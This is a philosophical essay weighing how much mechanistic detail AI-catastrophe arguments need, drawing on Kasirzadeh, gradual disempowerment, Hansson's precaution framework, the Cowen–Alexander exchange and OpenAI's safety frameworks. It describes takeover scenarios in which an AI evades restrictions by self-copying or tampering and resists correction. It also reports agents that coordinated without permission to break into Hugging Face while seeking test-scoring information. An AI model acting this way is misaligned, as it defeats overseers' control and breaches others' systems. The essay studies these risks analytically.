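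In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission does little harm by itself.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos and tailored propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments monitor everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

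This scenario is quite detailed about how trouble spreads but much vaguer about why nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast a crisis can travel, but it is an awkward example for irreversible collapse, since the world economy had grown past its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021. Connections also help people recover, because regions that still have power can send supplies to those that don't. For the collapse to be permanent, the damage would have to be so widespread that no region could help the others, or something would have to repeatedly set the survivors back.

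*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that doesn't even need a triggering shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and workers spend much of what they earn, so companies have a reason to make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

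If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this dependence disappears. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, and machines take over policing. People could still vote, and might even be rich, but they would have less and less effect on what happens. In the more extreme version, they also lose access to land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

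No AI has to plan any of this, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks. RAND's four conditions can't test the argument because they begin with an AI that wants to kill everyone.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces one version of this argument to a flowchart. More capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs as a result, and they can then no longer afford what they need to live. The flowchart makes one barrier obvious, since a government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income.

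Kulveit and colleagues argue that trying to fix the economy with state payments would leave people more exposed to whoever runs the state, because they would depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. They think the same problem arises if people rely on the state to protect their culture, or on culture to restrain the state.

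The comparison with oil states supports the claim that people's influence shrinks, but not the claim that the loss is permanent. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, a large army and a feared secret police, but a revolution still overthrew him in 1979. The way he fell does help Kulveit and colleagues' case. Strikes by oil workers cut off the government's income, and the army eventually refused to keep fighting for it. Neither could have happened if machines had pumped the oil and done the fighting. Automation could therefore make the loss permanent, but only if the government, or the AI behind it, needed almost no people.

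### Resistance, conflict and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticizes both scenarios for assuming that society would put up so little opposition. Jedlička says that they include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would reduce it, as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm.

English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička expects much larger movements if AI takes the jobs of skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, even if they had hardly used it. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different institutions,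 so AI may spread through them at different speeds. The mere expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, the "social singularity" of the title, that changes how AI develops or stops it.

The charge is a little unfair as it stands. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and she mentions feedback that contains a crisis until the crisis grows too large. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and suggest these would fail because a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it early. But in these scenarios resistance always fails, and sometimes it makes things worse. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond by watching them more closely. Neither paper shows that resistance would have to fail or backfire.

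Jedlička concludes that the future is less likely to be as smooth as these scenarios suggest, but allows that some pathways could still end in disempowerment. The criticism doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is impossible. That would require resistance to succeed in every scenario, and resistance has failed before, as when British troops put down the machine-breakers and the factories kept their machines.

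Whether the scenarios are *improbable* depends on how closely countries follow one another, because a global loss of control has to happen everywhere. Suppose the world has ten blocs, each with an 80% chance of losing control of its AI-run institutions. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that they aren't independent, because a bloc that keeps people in charge may fall behind its rivals and feel forced to copy them. If all ten always did what one leading bloc did, the chance would be 80%. Jedlička's point about different institutions could therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how strong the pressure to copy is, and neither side has evidence that would settle that.

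The strongest form of the criticism is that the scenarios are under-described. Kulveit and colleagues write that if these systems drift far enough from human interests, people would *likely* end up disempowered. To defend "likely", they would have to compare the pressures towards AI with the ways people might resist, and explain why the pressures would be stronger. Showing that disempowerment is possible takes only one believable course of events in which resistance fails for good, and their scenario of a state that needs neither workers nor soldiers is close to being one.

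Jedlička's alternative is no more complete. Jedlička lists many ways people might push back but concedes that the paper doesn't say under what conditions each would decide the outcome. Adding conflict to the story also doesn't make it safer in every respect, because rival blocs fighting over AI might more quickly bring about the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

### What a real break-in adds

A real event can replace one imagined step. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack.

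This supports the first row of the table above and part of the second, because the agents coordinated without permission and did something in the outside world as a result. A barrier also failed, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

The incident supports much less of the remaining pathway. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test's scoring, which gave them no reason to hold on to power. The attack lasted days, and METR doesn't know why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether people could stop agents that were determined to continue, the subject of the fourth row. No one has suggested that it came close to a catastrophe from which civilisation would have to recover.

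METR's account has limits too. Its investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. These limits hardly affect the conclusion that the agents in the incident coordinated, but they matter more for conclusions about what those agents were trying to achieve. Advocates should therefore be more careful when using the incident as evidence of dangerous goals than as evidence of ability.

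### Details that are dangerous to publish

A scenario that explained in full how an AI could kill everyone would also be a set of instructions, so a responsible author would leave some of it out. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss how harm could spread and how barriers could fail, but deliberately omit methods of causing harm.

This is a good reason to leave a step unexplained, but it isn't evidence that the step is possible. Readers can't tell whether the author is withholding a working method or doesn't have one. If the author has given no other reason to think the step is possible, readers are no better informed than before.

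Other people can sometimes check the details in private. From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to try to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. The laboratory considered their design credible. The government kept the design secret, but the public eventually learned that such people could produce one. Experts could similarly examine a worrying step in an AI scenario and publish their conclusion without the method. The public would have to rely on their word, but van Inwagen, despite his scepticism, accepts that we can learn from testimony what is possible.

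The danger of helping someone do harm also justifies only some of the missing details. It is a reason not to explain how to make a weapon, but an author can usually explain safely why survivors could never rebuild, or how voters might lose their influence for good. These were the weakest points in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, so the need for secrecy does not excuse them.

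### Models too complex to study

The other reply to the demand for a mechanism is that a realistic model of the danger may be too complicated for anyone to analyse. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make this case in *Extinction Risks from AI* about the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They ask what a model would have to contain to test the hypothesis, and take no side on whether it is true.

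They explain the method with a rocket. Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because she aimed it at the Moon's current position, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model for testing Bob's argument can leave out a great deal, but it must include the Moon's motion. If Alice builds a model in which the Moon stays still and the rocket lands, she has learned nothing about Bob's objection.

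The argument for extinction that they examine has four parts. People can't specify exactly what they value. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. Taken far enough, this would kill everyone. And a sufficiently powerful AI would get round any restrictions. A model that tests this argument must therefore satisfy several conditions:

- "Human" and "harm" can't be simple labels. A game in which the AI chooses between a button marked "help" and one marked "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people value.
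- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything in the model.
- Something in the model must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some means of getting round restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or doing something that its designers hadn't foreseen.

The model's builders must also have seriously tried to make it resemble the real world. Finally, to prove anything rigorously, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy in the model and show that it is the best. They can do this for toy problems and some versions of poker, but not for the real world or a simulation of it. Since each of the other conditions adds complexity, a model that meets them all may be impossible to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics behind such a risk might be impossible to detect with current scientific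 methods, whether or not the risk is real.

This problem affects both sides equally. An advocate can't treat the lack of a solvable model as a sign of danger. A sceptic who builds a simple model in which the AI stays harmless may have done what Alice did with her stationary Moon.

The result also concerns only AIs that can pursue a goal without limit. Kovarik and colleagues don't say whether anyone could build one, so even a proof of their hypothesis wouldn't show that an AI catastrophe is practically possible. Since they wrote in 2024, AI has helped to prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so a model that was too hard to solve then may become solvable. They also accept that researchers can run experiments in a model that nobody can solve. Car makers, for example, learn a lot from crash tests even though they can't calculate exactly how every piece of metal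 will bend.

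## When a possible catastrophe is reason enough to act

A passenger could die on any train journey, but people still take trains. So even a proof that AI catastrophe is practically possible would not settle what anyone should do about it. People who want governments to ban advanced AI, or companies to test it more carefully, must also show that the possibility justifies the action they want.

### Mere possibility arguments

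The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), examined arguments of this kind about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared that self-copying machines would replace humanity. Enthusiasts expected tiny devices to eradicate major diseases, and companies that freeze the dead expected nanotechnology to revive their customers. Hansson noticed that people on each side knew how uncertain the other side's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of their own.

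He defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action will lead to, or be followed by, certain consequences. The negative version is:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.

Therefore nobody should do A.

In the positive version, B is something good, and the conclusion is that somebody should do A. "AI could cure cancer, so we must build it faster" is a positive mere possibility argument, and "AI could destroy us, so we must stop building it" is a negative one.

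Some of these arguments are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should still listen, because he gives up nothing worth having by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. That is possible too, but the devices might also cure diseases better than present treatments do.

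The main difficulty is that people can invent mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that eventually leads to war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson calls such a possibility unspecific, because it is about equally credible whichever option we choose, and thinks we should usually ignore it. A *specific* possibility is more credible for some options than for others, and deserves attention. Danaher complained that the standard for what counts as possible in the AI debate was absurdly low, and we could use Hansson's distinction to raise it without estimating probabilities.

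### Hansson's five steps, applied to AI

By 2011 Hansson had developed these ideas into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for possible consequences that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, which check whether an opposite possibility cancels the argument out.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by their novelty, by whether they have any limits in space and time, and by whether they interfere with complex systems.
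5. Look for a course of action that people could defend in retrospect.

Applying the procedure to AI catastrophe goes beyond Hansson's own examples, and he might not accept the results.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scenario in which an AI with a badly specified goal improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. When people try to correct it, it anticipates and counters every attempt. The scenario is vague because it doesn't explain how the AI does this. Suppose an advocate uses this scenario to argue that companies should stop building more capable AI.

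Anyone who searches for other possibilities will soon find some that count against halting AI. An AI might design a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have ended civilisation. The philosopher Christian Munthe, in *The Price of Precaution*, lists AI among the technologies that people may need to prevent other extreme risks, so halting it could itself impose an extreme risk. A ban could also cause harm more directly, for example if governments enforced it with surveillance powers that they never gave up. Hansson warns that a one-sided search is most likely when only one side has resourceful or passionate supporters. Both sides of the AI debate have such supporters, which makes a one-sided search less likely.

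Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, gives several examples of how scientists have evaluated feared catastrophes. In 1969, people feared that polywater, a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into polywater and destroy all life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. Later, some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together, might destroy the planet. Physicists could answer that particles from space constantly hit the Earth with as much energy or more. This fact counted against every way the collider might cause a disaster, so they did not have to examine each one.

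Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, which is evidence that particle colliders are safe. Nobody has found comparable evidence about AI, since Earth has no history with superintelligences. Scientists can evaluate parts of the scenario, as RAND's team did with disease and industrial gases, but they can't test the claim that an AI "counters whatever people try". The evaluation so far has therefore neither refuted the scenario nor shown how its last step would happen.

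A sceptic might compare the vague AI scenario to the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Hansson says that we can disregard the vaccine claim partly because nobody has presented a plausible mechanism, so it has no more support than the idea that ice cream with strawberries causes autism. The lack of a mechanism weakens the AI claim too. But researchers had also tested the vaccine claim directly, by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and found no difference in autism rates. They can't test the AI claim this way because they can't compare worlds with and without a superintelligence.

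### The two symmetry tests

Hansson's *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect of the same action. The argument against the action fails if the opposite effect is at least as plausible as the feared one and matters at least as much. "AI could end civilisation" and "AI could save civilisation" are so vague that nobody can say which is more plausible, and Hansson counts that as a tie. If the two effects also matter equally, he adds in a note, the argument against building AI fails, but this doesn't show that companies should build it.

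The advocate can try to break the tie by asking which catastrophes AI would prevent. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of our lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion. (This reasoning isn't conclusive, because nobody would be here to make the calculation if we had died out.) So we probably don't urgently need AI to prevent a natural extinction. Disasters that people cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, are too recent for that record to reassure us, and AI might help to prevent them or help to bring them about. The advocate could also propose a delay that covers only the most autonomous systems. This would give up less of the benefit, because an AI that designs vaccines may not need to run by itself for weeks or control its own computers.

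People who expect AI to save us have to be specific as well. Hansson considers the claim that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination. He says biotechnology might do so instead, so without a credible outline of a solution, the claim supports research in general but not nanotechnology in particular. Someone who says AI might one day deflect an asteroid has the same problem, since better telescopes and rockets might do it without superintelligence.

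The *test of alternative causes* checks whether the harm is just as plausible without the action. People could engineer a lethal virus without AI, so that route to extinction only partly passes the test, though it does better if AI makes the work much easier. The scenario described by Swoboda and colleagues passes more clearly, because machines can't take permanent control of the world unless someone builds them.

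However, the result depends on who is deciding. The head of an AI company may say that if the company stopped, its rivals would build the same systems a few months later. If that is true, catastrophe is about as plausible whether or not the company stops, so the scenario gives the company little reason to stop alone. The scenario still supports an agreement that binds all the companies, because then nobody would build the systems.

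### How serious it is, and how it would look afterwards

AI catastrophe strongly fits all three of Hansson's signs of seriousness. An AI far more capable than people would be new. Extinction or permanent loss of control would affect the whole world forever. The AI would also act on economies and governments, which are complex systems that people don't fully understand.

The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the storyteller chose the ending. Polywater was also new, would also have spread everywhere, and would have disrupted every ecosystem on Earth. The three signs can help people decide which possibilities to examine first among those that pass the earlier steps, but a possibility can't pass those steps just by being terrible.

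Hansson calls the last step hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, people imagine themselves in each future that might follow and ask whether they could then defend the decision, given what they knew when they made it.

If companies take no precautions and an AI catastrophe follows, they could hardly defend having ignored a specific warning after some of the early steps it described had already happened. Governments would struggle to defend permanently banning advanced AI because of one vague scenario if it later became clear that the AI would have been safe and would have cured diseases that went on killing people. A temporary measure with a clear condition for ending it would be easier to defend in both cases, though not if there was good evidence at the time that it was too weak.

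Two of Hansson's examples illustrate the difference. In July 1974, researchers voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. At a conference the following February, they agreed that the dangers were manageable, and they then resumed the work with safeguards. They lost some months, but their caution is easy to defend even though the feared disaster never came. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when Hansson wrote in 2020. The ban was defensible at first, but not after the evidence had changed.

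### Cowen's request for a model

Under Hansson's procedure, adding detail strengthens a case, but the procedure doesn't specify who must supply it. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the people worried about AI should. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he links to an interview in which he argued that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. He also challenged Yudkowsky and others to produce a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked well-informed people for one and concluded that some twenty years of serious discussion had produced none. Someone opened a prediction market on whether he would publicly acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023.

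Cowen was asking for a model, which is more than a mechanism. Someone can explain each step of a car theft without writing any equations. A model has the advantage of making people state their assumptions, so that others can change one and see how the result changes. By that standard, Cowen's complaint was too sweeping, since Barrett and Baum had published their fault tree in 2017 and Carlsmith his six premises in 2021. But the fault tree had no probabilities, and Carlsmith's probabilities were his own judgements.

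A formal model can also make guesses look more solid than they are. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) describes the writer Rohit Krishnan's version of the Drake equation for advanced AI. The original equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we might detect, by multiplying factors such as the share of planets on which life appears. Astronomers have got wildly different answers because they don't know several of the factors. An equation for AI catastrophe would identify which factors people need to estimate, but it wouldn't provide evidence for the estimates.

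According to the Cato Institute, Cowen has since joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and others in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The statement is about jobs and wealth, so it doesn't show that he now fears extinction. But it suggests that he disagrees with Yudkowsky less about how capable AI will become than about what would follow.

### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

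Earlier in 2023, Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He accepted that extinction is "a distant possibility", but said the same of every other future anyone might imagine. He thought people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than how a changed world would work. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

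Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and tested three candidates on a hypothetical case in which an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching Earth.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless somebody has strong evidence. But nobody knows how often alien starships wipe out the species they visit, and we would still worry. For AI, people can choose whichever past cases suit them. About a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more intelligent species of human has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. (The second list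 is doubtful, since some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors instead of losing to them, but he needs it only to show that the choice of cases decides the answer.)

Cowen may have meant that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible futures. But thinking of more harmless reasons for the starship's visit, such as aliens wanting to buy uranium or convert us to their religion, would not make the visit safer. Or he may have meant that we should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compares this with the early days of COVID-19, when some doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied whether it did, and it turned out that it did.

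Alexander is right about all three, but his rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says that if we know nothing about whether "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a 50% chance. The same rule would have us give 50% each to the claims that bloxors are entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, though at most one can be true. His 33% for human extinction has to come from other reasons, which the post doesn't give.

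He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who did not simply infer safety from ignorance. Cowen pointed out that people were right, on balance, to go ahead with fire without knowing what it would do. That is some evidence for going ahead with AI, though we can only draw such evidence from gambles that humanity survived.

A possibility can be specific, in Hansson's sense, even when we know almost nothing about it. Cowen treats extinction as an unspecific possibility, no more relevant to AI than any other far-off future. But a machine takeover is more credible if companies build machines far more capable than people, just as alien conquest is more credible when a starship is approaching. That makes the possibility worth investigating, though it doesn't support Alexander's 33% or justify a particular policy.

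How much detail people can fairly demand probably depends on what the advocate is asking for. The visitor with the pistol should put it down without first asking for a mathematical model, but a government considering a permanent worldwide ban should ask for far more than a sketch.

### The precautionary principle needs a threshold

Some people appeal to the precautionary principle to justify acting before a scenario has been worked out in detail. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses the principle in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, in a reply to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Very roughly, she says, decision-makers should not choose policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm.

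The word "suitable" is needed because, without some minimum likelihood, the principle would apply to every imaginable disaster. It would forbid all chemical research, in case some new substance destroyed all life, and it would forbid both building AI and banning it, since either might end in catastrophe. Munthe's version says that when an activity *may* produce great harm, we have reason to ensure that nobody undertakes it unless somebody has *shown* that the risks are not too serious. He insists that such a rule must not systematically paralyse decisions, so people have to decide what "may" and "show" require. A vague scenario is more than enough if "may" refers to epistemic possibility, but it falls short if "may" refers to practical possibility.

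Munthe finds that most attempts to set a probability below which we may ignore a risk are more or less arbitrary. We could try to avoid setting such a threshold by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, but a vague scenario gives us no reason to choose a probability of one in a million over one in a billion. If the harm is eight billion deaths, the first gives 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable expense, and the second gives eight. The same calculation applies to any catastrophe that a ban might cause.

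Munthe describes two ways to decide how much precaution is justified. One gives equal weight to risks and chances of benefit of the same size. The other, which he develops himself, gives extra weight to avoiding harm. If one option already offers the people affected an acceptable mix of risks and chances of benefit, the risks of the other options become harder to justify. On his view, the case for delaying more capable AI depends partly on how good life would be without it. A country where most people are safe and comfortable has less reason to take the risk than one where many children die of diseases that AI might help to cure.

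Even an exact threshold would leave a problem that Vredenburgh takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Suppose that a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an AI catastrophe, and that companies release a thousand new systems, each of which independently adds a 0.01% chance. Every release is a hundred times safer than the rule requires. Together, they carry a risk of about 9.5%:

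1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The principle permits each release but forbids the series, and Vredenburgh says it doesn't specify which to consider. She doubts that politicians will consider the series, given how they have handled climate change.

Cappelen and colleagues suggested that a serious accident is more likely to produce a ban than careful reflection is. Vredenburgh shares their doubt about careful reflection but sees two problems with relying on accidents. First, accumulative AI risks might build up without an early warning. This happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks held less and less cash in reserve but could borrow from one another when they ran short, so no bank failed early enough to warn regulators in time. Second, a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means to protect other people.

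### What OpenAI's framework requires

Some organisations have had to write down how much support a possible harm needs before they act on it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company must measure a dangerous capability and prepare safeguards. It covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a "Tracked Category", a capability must create a risk that meets five conditions:

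- **Plausible:** it must be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale above.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

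The "net new" condition serves much the same purpose as Hansson's test of alternative causes. A vague scenario fails the first condition, since "the AI outwits us" does not specify a pathway.

Failing has limited consequences, because OpenAI also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that don't meet the five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. These include an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its safeguards. They are among the abilities that a takeover story needs. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and in some cases extra safeguards. (The first version of the framework, from December 2023, even had a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.)

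The pathway condition is also less strict than it sounds. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, and says a sudden acceleration could create new risks faster than the company could identify or control them. Much like *AI 2027*, this pathway is detailed in its early steps and vague in its last ones, and OpenAI itself describes the consequences as hard to predict. So an advocate could meet OpenAI's standard without showing how humanity would lose, as long as the early steps were clear and measurable.

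### California and the European Union

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with two newer sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but the newer document uses a different standard. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This standard reflects California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI also says it develops risk scenarios and threat models for how such risks could arise, as the European code calls for.

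A "foreseeable and material" risk has to be more than epistemically possible. Chemists had not yet ruled out that polywater could destroy the oceans, but that alone did not make the harm foreseeable. The definition does cover harms far smaller than human extinction, so an advocate who wants a company to act under it only needs to explain how AI could contribute to a cyberattack that killed 51 people. The definition also focuses on a single incident, which fits such an attack much better than the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

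OpenAI's list of risks under these rules includes loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company therefore has to consider this danger whether or not anyone outside has described a convincing route. The standards compare as follows:

| Standard | What it asks for | Would "the AI outwits us and takes over" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Tracked Categories | An identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and four other conditions | No |
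| OpenAI's Research Categories | A capability that could contribute to severe harm | Probably, once someone names the capability |
| California's catastrophic risk, as OpenAI applies it | A foreseeable and material risk | Not by itself |
| The EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Scenarios through which a systemic risk could arise | As a topic to work on, but not as a finished scenario |

### Acting on what nobody can rule out

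Once OpenAI has accepted a pathway, it uses a much lower standard to decide whether a particular model has reached the dangerous level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. A model with these capabilities could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

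"We cannot rule it out" claims only epistemic possibility, the weakest kind of claim in the debate. It was reasonable to act on it here because OpenAI had test results pointing to the danger and had already worked out why the capability would matter. Someone who can't rule out an AI takeover only because nobody has studied the question is in a very different position. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI reported that after further tests it believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

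Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These are large burdens for a company, but OpenAI can resume training later, so its precaution is more like the researchers' pause of 1974 than a permanent ban.

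OpenAI said that August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and its later proposals would have developers supply more of the detail. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that are hard to predict.

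Developers are well placed to supply the detail, since they know far more about their systems than outsiders do. But "the AI outwits us" is no easier for them to rebut with a safety case than it is for a critic to check. They would have to show either that the model lacks some ability that every takeover needs, or that their safeguards would stop every route on a list of takeover routes, which someone would first have to write.
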